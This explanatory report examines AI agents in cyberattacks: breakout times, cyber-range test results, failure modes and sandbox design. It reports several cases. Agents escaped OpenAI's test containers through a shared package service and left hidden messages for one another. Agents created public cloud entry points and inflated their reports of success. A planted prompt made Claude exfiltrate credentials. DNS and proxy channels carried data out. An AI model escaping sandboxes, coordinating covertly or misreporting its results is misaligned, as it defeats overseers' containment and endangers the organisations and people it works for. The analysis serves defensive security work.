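Statistics on real intrusions usually give the breakout time, a measure CrowdStrike introduced in 2018. The average was 1 hour and 58 minutes in that year's report. For criminal intrusions, the average was 48 minutes in the 2025 report and 29 minutes in the 2026 report, which covers 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

*2026 Global Threat Report Wrapped* (2026), CrowdStrike's annual review, describes the latest change as a 65% increase in speed, which is equivalent to a 40% drop in time, from 48 minutes to 29.

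CrowdStrike may never publish a comparable average for 2026, because it is abandoning the measure and hasn't settled on a replacement. Its president, Michael Sentonas, said at its conference in September that there was no gap left to measure, which is an exaggeration given that the last published average was 29 minutes. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said he had been wrong to call the 27-second breakout machine speed. Columbus quotes him as saying, "This was human speed with better tools."

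Newer figures for single intrusions don't isolate the effect of AI. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a case from the first half of the year in which a criminal group, SNARKY SPIDER, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group broke into online services that shared a single login, so one account gave access to many of them.

Unit 42's most quoted number, 72 minutes for attackers to steal data, applies to "the fastest cases we investigated" (Unit 42, quoted by Columbus), not to a typical intrusion. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports more broadly that the time attackers need to steal data fell from 285 minutes to 72 in 2025, and attributes the change to AI.

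Criminals have also found ways to save time without AI. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access on to others. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this partly to the first group installing the second group's malware in advance.

### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues that AI has little to do with how fast attacks move. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay on his blog, MalwareTech, he points out that attackers automated their work decades ago with software much faster than any language model.

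The Morris worm infected about 10% of the internet within 24 hours in 1988. In 2003, another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every machine it could infect in under ten minutes. At that rate, one infected machine becomes more than 65,000 in 2 minutes and 16 seconds. The agent in Unit 42's 140-minute campaign ran about 13 commands in the same amount of time, on average.

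Hutchins accepts that human operators still do most of the work after getting into a network, when they gain privileges and move between machines. He thinks security companies that warn of attacks at machine speed mean that AI could automate this part. But the usual routes through a network don't vary much. For instance, support staff sign in to employees' computers with powerful accounts, and intruders who control one of those computers can steal the credentials. Companies also reuse one administrator password on every machine, or leave passwords in configuration files. Hutchins believes an ordinary script could follow most of these routes from start to finish. He suggests criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough by hand.

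Hutchins also cites CrowdStrike's graph of breakout times, which fell steadily from 2021 to 2025. The decline began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so something other than generative AI must have started it. CrowdStrike points to a few attackers who use AI and to an 89% increase in attacks by such groups, but Hutchins finds little evidence that these groups lowered the average breakout time.

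Hutchins's last point is that every attack involving AI makes headlines, while ordinary phishing doesn't. PromptLock, which reporters and security companies presented as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. Most criminals want cheap and reliable tools, and they can already buy malware, phishing and access to company networks as services. Hutchins estimates that hiring people could cost less than using a leading model.

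The view that attackers sped up through better tools and organisation is largely convincing, since Kurtz's remark about the 27-second breakout and Mandiant's handover times both support it. AI may also have contributed to the drop from 48 to 29 minutes, but an average over all criminal intrusions can't show how much.

The Slammer worm shows that fast attacks are not new, but it is a weaker comparison because it never had to find a password or work out which server would accept it. A fairer test would compare an agent with a person or a script in the same unfamiliar network, but Hutchins could find no reliable benchmark that compares breakout times this way.

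### What a script would have to foresee

Several intrusions from 2026 show agents changing course after a failure, which is harder to script than a fixed route. CrowdStrike traced one attacker who compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. A supervisor AI agent chose each task, and another agent carried it out. In one network, security controls blocked the agents' first attempt. Twenty-nine seconds later, the agents tried to reach the domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts, through database software. After another 17 minutes, they had taken five password hashes, scrambled forms of passwords that intruders can sometimes use in place of the originals. According to Columbus, the attacker stole credentials and medical records from at least one of the organisations.

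In the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked, one agent tried five ways of gaining higher privileges, one after another. When ready-made attack programs didn't run on a machine, it built its own version there. Another agent broke into a Linux server and used stolen credentials to move to a Windows server. Within two minutes it began planting web shells, and in the next 26 minutes it put five variants in more than 40 places. A third agent, inside the cloud systems of a US hospitality and gaming company, found the names of storage areas and immediately targeted the payment and financial data.

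A programmer could have prepared for some of this, because scripts are good at trying five methods in order or copying web shells to 40 places. It is harder to write a script in advance that can cope when a program won't run on a particular machine, or recognise from a name which storage area holds payment data. Hutchins may be right that a script could handle each common situation, but someone has to write it before the attack.

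Meyers said VAULT PANDA's agent seemed to learn while CrowdStrike watched, but he gave no details and was speaking at his own company's conference. The Zhuhai hacker's agent also adapted quickly, choosing another target when one failed, but it didn't break into any of them.

Attackers seem to be adopting agents faster than Hutchins suggests. Nicole reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 groups that used agents in a 30-day period in 2026, more than in the whole previous year. By October, CrowdStrike's staff had recorded three times as many such intrusions in the second half of the year as in the first. Some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder. CrowdStrike recognised the agents in four of its cases only because the attackers had left their tools in folders that anyone could open, so it may also be missing more careful attackers.

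Google and Mandiant have also seen this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intrusions that attackers largely automated with agent frameworks. In September the group had written that the more advanced attackers were beginning to make this change, which is compatible with Hutchins's view that most criminals haven't made it.

AI therefore probably explains little of the fall in breakout times up to 2025. In the 2026 cases, it let attackers avoid many of the pauses that occurred when people did the work by hand. The best evidence is Unit 42's measurements before and after an agent took over, but the comparison is imperfect because the people may have been doing different work from the agents. How much time agents save over a whole intrusion is still unknown.

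### What defenders have to beat

For a defender it matters less why intruders are fast than whether the response is faster. To stop an intruder at the foothold, a company has to satisfy this condition:

T_detect + T_decide + T_contain < T_breakout

T_breakout and T_detect both start when the intruder gets in, and T_detect ends when someone or something raises an alert. T_decide runs from the alert until the company chooses what to do, and T_contain runs from that choice until the intruder can't get any further.

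CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and dealing with it within 60. These steps could take up to 71 minutes if done one after another. That was fast enough when the average breakout took 1 hour and 58 minutes, but too slow once the average fell to 48 minutes, and the company now considers the rule largely obsolete. A 28-minute response would beat an average breakout of 29 minutes, but it would still be too slow to stop intruders who are much faster than average.

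Detection is often the quickest part of the response. On 21 September 2026 attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers. The institute believes that AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. It detected the intrusion after 19 minutes, took 19 hours to organise a first response and plan the containment, and needed another nine hours to contain the attack. Instant detection would have shortened the response by only about 1%. A company with paid staff on call should respond faster, since the volunteers had to meet in person first.

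Hutchins (MalwareTech) sees the same problem in ordinary companies. The security software often raises the alert in time, but analysts are busy with false alarms and other departments want to discuss the response first, so disconnecting a machine can take days. He gives the example of a company that needs 30 minutes to remove an intruder. Even if AI handled the alert within milliseconds, an average human attacker would still get away.

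Dekel and Fakterman, by contrast, told The Jerusalem Post that the only effective defence was AI-based security that detects intrusions as fast as the intruders move. Their employer sells such systems. Hutchins answers that language models are slow, and calculates that one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to assess a text as long as his essay. He overstates the delay because he uses the speed at which models write text, and they read it much faster. But the Dutch case supports his main point that faster analysis doesn't help much if nobody is allowed to act on it.

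Twenty-seven seconds is too short for a committee to decide how to respond. For alerts that are rarely wrong, such as those for credential theft, Hutchins recommends that software isolate the machine and lock the account without waiting for a person or a language model. If the alert was false, the company can reconnect the machine. A company can also lengthen the breakout time by removing stored passwords and blocking unnecessary connections between machines.

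The condition changes when the agent belongs to the organisation. An outsider who hijacks Tarnside's delivery agent can start copying the customer database without any lateral movement, so Tarnside has to respond before the first serious harm, which may come long before a breakout. But Tarnside can also switch the agent off. Columbus suggests measuring how quickly security teams can shut down their own agents. At OpenAI on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test. Nearly all of that time was T_decide.

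AI can speed up the decision when there is too much evidence for people to read. Hugging Face had language-model agents go through its log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible, because a person who spent ten seconds on each event would need about 47 hours, or six working days, just to read the log once.

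Hugging Face first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. The intruding agents had run with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, so they had worked under fewer restrictions than the people investigating them. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

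## How often agents succeed in controlled tests

Controlled tests can show how often agents succeed because testers can count every attempt. Real incidents can't, since attackers and victims rarely publicise failed attacks. The newest results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-protected practice network in every run they completed, with no human help. Until April 2026, no model had finished even AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network.

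### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a network built for testing attacks safely. Its builders set up ordinary computers, accounts and services, usually with flaws or careless settings that form at least one route to a goal. An agent starts at a fixed point with limited time or tokens, and the testers reset the range before the next run.

A range based on Tarnside Freight might have five steps: open the shared drive, find the password in the old script, sign in to the booking server, find the database login there, and copy the customer records. An agent that gets into the server but never finds the database login completes three of the five. Some testers report the average number of steps completed, some count the machines the agent took over, and some count only the runs that reached the final goal. An agent could average four steps at Tarnside and still score zero on the last measure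 because it never copied the records.

Success rates also depend on how many attempts an agent gets. Some tests count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent with a 30% chance per attempt would solve about 66% of the tasks.

Agents sometimes report successes that never happened, so *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses software to check each reported success against evidence from the running systems.

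### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range that the two OpenAI models solved, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI intended it to have no route through. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has three separate Windows systems, for the corporate, management and research departments. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, and security software monitors the machines automatically.

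Each agent started on a machine that could connect to the network, but the agent had no login for the network. Its goal was to get the password hash of the main administrator account in the research department's system. AISI gave it no other guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
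| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Some news stories compare the two times, but the five months don't measure how long a human attacker would need.

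The agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. In the Incalmo tests, by contrast, older models had done badly whenever they had to write their own commands.

Part of the result came from an error in the router's settings, which let the agents reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first. The runs are therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with some agents starting outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

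Other conditions helped the agents. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the newer model with its safeguards against hacking switched off. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The security software worked automatically, but nobody was there to respond to what it found.

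The range is harder to compare with a real company because it is small, with no cloud systems or real users. An agent has less to search but also fewer ways in. At Tarnside, the intruder reached the booking server using a password that someone had left in a script and forgotten, and nobody at the invented company has made that mistake. Many companies could therefore be easier to break into than Zero Energy, even with larger networks.

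AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do, but agents could still succeed less often on a real network with an alert security team. Twelve runs is also a small sample. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 75%, it would still have about a 3% chance of succeeding in all 12.

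### Why long attacks are hard

Models learned to solve single hacking problems well before they could complete attacks on whole simulated networks. In tests AISI published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, in which an agent must exploit a flaw to find a hidden string. It completed AISI's 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network in only three of ten attempts.

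Part of the difference is simple arithmetic. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attack, its chance of completing *n* steps in a row is:

P = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete a 32-step task in only 19% of runs, because 0.95³² is about 0.19. At 99% per step, it would complete the task in 72% of runs, nearly four times as often.

Agents usually get more than one chance. If an agent can try each step up to *r* times, and the tries are independent, it finishes with probability:

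P = [1 − (1 − p)ʳ]ⁿ

| Success rate per try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

An agent's ability to recover from mistakes can matter more than how rarely it makes them. An agent that fails one try in five but gets three tries at each step is more likely to finish than an agent that fails one try in 100 and can never retry.

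The table assumes that the agent always notices a failure. Suppose it gets each step right 95% of the time but notices only half of its failures. Allowing one retry per step then raises its chance of finishing from 19% to 43%, rather than to the 92% it would reach if it noticed every failure. At Tarnside, an agent that wrongly believes it has signed in to the booking server won't try the password again, and will start looking for a database login on a server it doesn't control.

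Retries also help less if they aren't independent, and an agent that sends the same wrong command three times gains almost nothing. Retries don't help at all with a step the model can't do. Many real runs probably end at steps like that, so the formula is better for understanding why reliability matters than for predicting a particular score.

### AISI's earlier ranges

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections, with flaws that lead from first access to control of the whole network. The agents face no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm.

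*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. With 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the range's 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8.

Letting the agent use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million also improved results, by up to 59%. This required no special skill from the testers, who only had to let it run longer. Progress was log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, and it hadn't levelled off at 100 million.

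A 59% gain would raise Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6. That is close to the average of 16 that the technology news site The Decoder reports for the model in AISI's April tests, which allowed 100 million tokens.

With ten times as many tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps on average, but still fell 16 short of the full 32. If each further tenfold increase added another six steps, it would need around 500 times as many tokens again to average all 32. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with this model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so one complete attack would cost about $40,000.

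Two months later, a better model, Claude Mythos Preview, achieved it on the original budget. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps and completed all of them in three of its ten runs, which were the first full takeovers of The Last Ones. The other seven runs must have averaged just under 18 steps, so the failed attacks got more than halfway on average.

The second half of the range is probably harder, though. The best single run by any of the seven earlier models completed 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The last ten steps would take the other eight hours, or about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes each for the first 22. (AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.) An average of 22 steps therefore overstates how close an agent was to finishing.

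In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model achieved full takeovers in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on the industrial range, Cooling Tower, according to AISI results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The best model in the earlier comparison had completed at most three of Cooling Tower's seven steps.

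Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six times in another. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no model had solved that range before.

Models that anyone can download are some months behind closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether runs like these stall because the model lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

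AISI estimates that open models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on both single tasks and cyber ranges, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that continued, attackers could have a downloadable model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. But AISI warns that open models may not repeat the largest recent jumps on the same schedule.

### Results on other networks

A model that does well on AISI's ranges may do much worse elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all its completed runs. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested it on scenarios that require a full attack, with planning and recovery from failures, and it succeeded 59% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time, although it never solved Zero Energy.

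Irregular also asked the models to find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, called Elite.

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China built eight ranges that resemble company networks, with 156 internal machines in total. Agents start from one entry point and can't connect directly to most of the other machines, so they have to work out which machine gives access to the next. Many of the services have no flaw, and some of the ranges include code-building systems and AI applications.

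The best of the six systems Liu and colleagues tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's scaffold for programming work. It completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. In a separate test on 15 real web applications, it exploited 16.1% of 110 flaws. Agents also found flaws that the researchers hadn't known about, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

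Liu and colleagues then gave the agents hints, the most generous of which included a map of the network and the names of its flaws. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's score inside the networks rose to 46.3%. It still failed more than half of the tasks, so not knowing where to look can't have been its only major difficulty. GPT-5.5 came out in spring 2026, and the Astra models would probably do better.

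A result can also depend heavily on the scaffold. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US consulting firm's test in which 18 models tried to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. The firm then tried a cheap scaffold, which closed the gap between Mythos and the rest. In the Incalmo tests, small models also did well once other software carried out their plans. A ranking of models on a simple scaffold may therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker could do with a cheaper model and better software.

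### Where agents get stuck

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) examined why agents fail in a Windows network with no active defender. The study used the Autonomous Adversary system, in which one part plans, another runs the commands and a third checks the results. The same model does the planning and the checking.

In the first scenario, the agent started on an ordinary employee's workstation while an administrator was signed in to it. In the second, it started with administrator rights on a gateway server and had to reach a restricted file. A human expert divided the first attack into nine tasks and the second into ten. The agent sometimes received the expert's list, sometimes wrote its own, and sometimes got only the goal and had to explore.

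Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the best run for each model and setting, then used five other AI models to identify the main obstacle in each run from its full logs. The obstacles were mostly in obtaining credentials and moving to other machines. Even with the expert's list, no agent reached the last three tasks of the second scenario.

When agents worked only from the goal, the judges usually blamed failures on planning. For example, an agent might skip a check that a later step depended on. Planning was the most common diagnosis in five of the seven runs with complete results, and tied for first in another. When agents had the expert's list in the first scenario, the judges mostly blamed the commands. The plan was workable, but the agent used the wrong tool, account, machine or syntax.

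The second scenario fits this pattern less neatly. The judges mostly blamed planning or a failure to adapt when agents had the expert's list, but mostly blamed commands when agents wrote their own lists. The judges often disagreed with one another, and no human checked their diagnoses. The findings are useful for identifying types of failure but not for estimating how common each one is.

One type of mistake is losing track of the situation. For example, an agent that has learned an administrator's username may act as if it also had the password. Lohrasbi and colleagues had to instruct the AI judges not to make the same mistake.

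Another is failing to recover. After a refused login, an agent may change the tool, the syntax or the machine's name but keep using the same wrong password. Lohrasbi and colleagues count this as repetition. To recover, the agent would have to question the assumption that failed, perhaps by checking whether the account exists on that machine.

The agents' checks on their own work could make both problems worse. Another model rated the checking part's explanations of its verdicts for caution, and gave them 0.92 out of 1 when they reported a failure but 0.70 when they reported a success. These scores don't measure how many reported successes were false, but they suggest that agents too readily judge that a step has worked. In the calculation for 32 steps, missing half of the failures more than halved the benefit of a retry.

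Malformed output was mainly a problem for the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce commands in the format the software needed and didn't complete even the first task of the second scenario. The strongest models in this study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, date from late 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra's experiments in Zero Energy are an example of the kind of recovery that these models often failed to make, although nobody has published the same analysis for GPT-6.2 Astra.

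### Tests with defences

Retries are riskier in a defended network than in an undefended test range, where they only use more tokens. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of raising an alert that leads to the agent's removal. The agent then gets through 32 actions undetected 19% of the time. If it needs two tries for each step, it takes 64 actions and gets through undetected only 4% of the time.

Automatic security controls can also stop agents that nobody has noticed. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents already inside a system can set up persistence. It runs the same 128 tasks with and without the systems' built-in controls, which include rules that reject unapproved or unsigned software. Switching the controls on lowered success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points. The agents then succeeded at 7 to 17 of the 128 tasks, even with three attempts at each.

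When a security rule blocked a command, the agents often treated the refusal as an ordinary error. They repeated the command with small changes until they ran out of turns, and rarely tried a different method. This is one reason the success rates calculated for independent retries are too high. But the controls didn't stop every attempt, and an intruder may need only one method that works.

Liu and colleagues built some of their ranges with antivirus software, honeypots and a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents could sometimes alter their attack code to get past a machine's protection, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs that a security team could have used.

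In a dynamic cyber range, AI defenders work against AI attackers during the attack. Adding defenders to a range has reduced attackers' success rates by between 0 and 55%. This variation suggests that an AI defender does not guarantee safety, and that its value depends on the network and the attacker.

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no defenders, so nobody knows how many of the 23 successful attacks a security team would have stopped. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, which would have given defenders time to respond if the agent had triggered an alert early. AISI's results don't show whether the agents could have avoided detection, or kept their access once someone started looking for them.

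### What a successful attack costs

Hutchins's estimate that attackers could hire people for less than the cost of a leading model rests on the first Mythos result. An attacker who keeps trying until an attack works pays, on average:

Cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

In his essay, MalwareTech puts the price of 100 million tokens at $2,500 to $12,500, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes. At 100 million tokens per attempt and three successes in ten attempts, a successful attack costs about $8,000 to $42,000 on average.

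Hutchins's estimate was probably too high even when he wrote it. It works out to $25 to $125 per million tokens, while AISI's $85 for a full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 works out to 85 cents per million. Mythos was a more expensive model, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. An agent rereads most of the same text on every turn of its loop, and model providers usually give a large discount for text they have just processed. Hutchins's range does not include that discount.

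The newer results change the estimate much more. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on a much better protected network, at a median cost of $168. Hutchins's figures are 48 to 250 times higher. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, cost $429. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. An expert who took that long would have to work for $8.40 an hour to match GPT-6.2 Astra's cost, and Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones.

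The $168 doesn't include what an attacker would spend on preparing the scaffold, choosing a victim and turning stolen data into money. A failed attempt on a real company may also alert it. A criminal also can't simply buy the version that AISI tested. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it monitors. Attackers have used prompts to get around models' safeguards before, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, but this takes extra work and risks losing the account.

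Downloadable models avoid those restrictions and are cheaper. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 141 times for the price of one median success with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each run had even a 1% chance of working, at least one would probably succeed. But V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, so its chance of taking over a whole network may be close to zero. A company would also likely notice 141 attempts on its network.

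## What sandboxes can limit

Tests like these are safe only while the agents stay inside the practice network. Testers rely on sandboxes to contain the agents, as do companies that let agents run code on company computers.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Suppose a developer at Tarnside Freight has an agent write and run code on a laptop. Without a sandbox, every program the agent starts has the developer's permissions, so it can open both the booking software and the developer's saved passwords.

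The lightest sandboxes restrict a process, which is a running program. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The developer sets a list of permitted folders and connections, and the kernel blocks everything else. Any program that the restricted one starts has the same limits.

A container gives programs their own view of the files, the network and the other programs running. Code in a container on the laptop might have access to only the booking project and a few tools. But the container still uses the laptop's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could give the code control of the whole machine. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* describes a stronger version, gVisor, which handles most of the code's requests itself. Malicious code would have to break gVisor first, and even then would have only limited access to the real kernel.

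A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the laptop.

| Boundary | What it keeps from the agent | Where a flaw could let the agent out |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Files and connections that aren't on the list | The laptop's kernel, or a mistake in the list |
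| Container | Everything on the laptop that the developer hasn't shared with it | The laptop's kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The same, and most direct contact with the kernel | gVisor, and then usually the kernel as well |
| Virtual machine | The same, and the laptop's kernel | The hypervisor or the devices it imitates |

Anthropic warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because hypervisors have flaws too. But virtual machines no longer have to be slow or large. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, starts each in under an eighth of a second and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory to what the code inside needs. Giving each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack its own virtual machine would have added less than 4 gigabytes in total.

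These boundaries protect only what is outside them. If the developer shares a whole home folder with the virtual machine, the agent can read the passwords in it. Sharing the project as read-only stops the agent from changing the code, but the agent can still read any credentials in it, like those in the old script on Tarnside's shared drive.

### What the agent can do over the network

An agent that never leaves its machine can still send out the files it is allowed to read, or attack other companies. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt. The prompt looked like routine work, but it included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it in Claude Code. Anthropic then reran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials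 in 24 of those runs.

Claude's defences against prompt injection look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Either hiding the credentials from the agent or blocking the outside address would have prevented the theft. A company needs both restrictions because each protects the other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted access to files could alter the system to give itself a network connection.

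For egress, a company has three basic options:

| Egress | What the agent can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Install any package and read any website | It can send data anywhere, receive orders from outsiders and attack other systems |
| Approved destinations only | Install from known sources and use chosen services | It can misuse anything those services offer |
| None | Work with the files and tools it already has | It can damage what is inside, and may find an indirect route out |

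Blocking all egress is the safest of these options and the most inconvenient. Most software depends on packages, ready-made code that developers download, and an agent that can't download them may be unable to run the program it is meant to repair. An approved list lets the agent download from known sources, but someone has to decide whether to add each new one.

A sandbox can block internet access and still let an agent use packages downloaded beforehand. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex downloads packages in a setup phase and by default goes offline before the agent starts work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it also removes any secrets configured for the setup. If the agent later finds it needs another package, it can't download it unless the user allows internet access.

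By default, Codex browses by searching an index of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. This makes it harder for an outsider to put hostile text in front of the model. It also blocks one way to send out stolen data, because a request for a live page goes to the site's owner and the requested address can itself contain that data.

A list of approved destinations can allow far more than it seems to. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's API to function. Outsiders reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files through that API to an attacker's account. The proxy, a program that checks and relays the sandbox's traffic, allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now thinks of each approved destination as a "capability grant", because approving it lets the agent use every function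 available there. The proxy now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token.

Anthropic says this proxy, which it wrote itself, failed, while the older and widely used isolation software held. However, the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad. Approving a large code-sharing site such as GitHub creates the same problem, because an agent that can download from it may also be able to upload to it.

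A sandbox with "no internet access" can also have a way to exchange data with the outside. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes one such case, the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked web connections but allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. The security company Check Point showed that these queries could carry data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

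### The shared service at OpenAI

OpenAI ran each ExploitGym test in its own container and gave the agents no direct internet access. A shared package service downloaded software for them, which OpenAI intended to reduce outside contact and make installations more reliable. In some research tasks, agents could also get web pages through a second shared service with central rules.

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine underneath their containers, and one of them tried to connect directly to the internet. The network controls still blocked the connection, presumably because they ran somewhere the agent didn't control. The agent then got out through the package service.

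A graph like Tarnside's would have shown the danger. It would have had no arrow from the agents to the internet, but one from the agents to the package service and another from the service to the internet. OpenAI meant the agents to use the service only to request packages, but previously unknown flaws in the service made other uses possible.

The agents set up their first message board without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service, which let them write files there, so agents in separate containers could leave each other notes. In early July OpenAI withdrew the credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. About two days later, the agents had another way to leave messages. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers, advises separate environments for users or workloads that must not share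 data, but ExploitGym's separate containers still shared the package service.

The service OpenAI had provided for fetching web content had a similar weakness, because it also passed on requests that changed data. In May, agents doing unrelated research used it to create files on Hugging Face, with access tokens that other people had accidentally made public.

### The redesign

On 20 July OpenAI stopped ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. It required small virtual machines for all work in that research environment, blocked all outbound traffic at first, and cut off the package service.

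The permanent design, which OpenAI described in August, requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services. High-risk work is not allowed direct or indirect internet access, except to a service with cached pages when a task needs it. Other research can use that service to fetch live pages only if OpenAI approves each case.

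The restrictions also have to keep working after a service inside them is compromised. On 19 July, agents with administrator rights created new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The new design is supposed to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

Two layers help most when no single flaw gets an agent past both. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that an agent gets through each layer separately, and c is the chance that it finds one route around both, then its chance of escape is:

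P = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂

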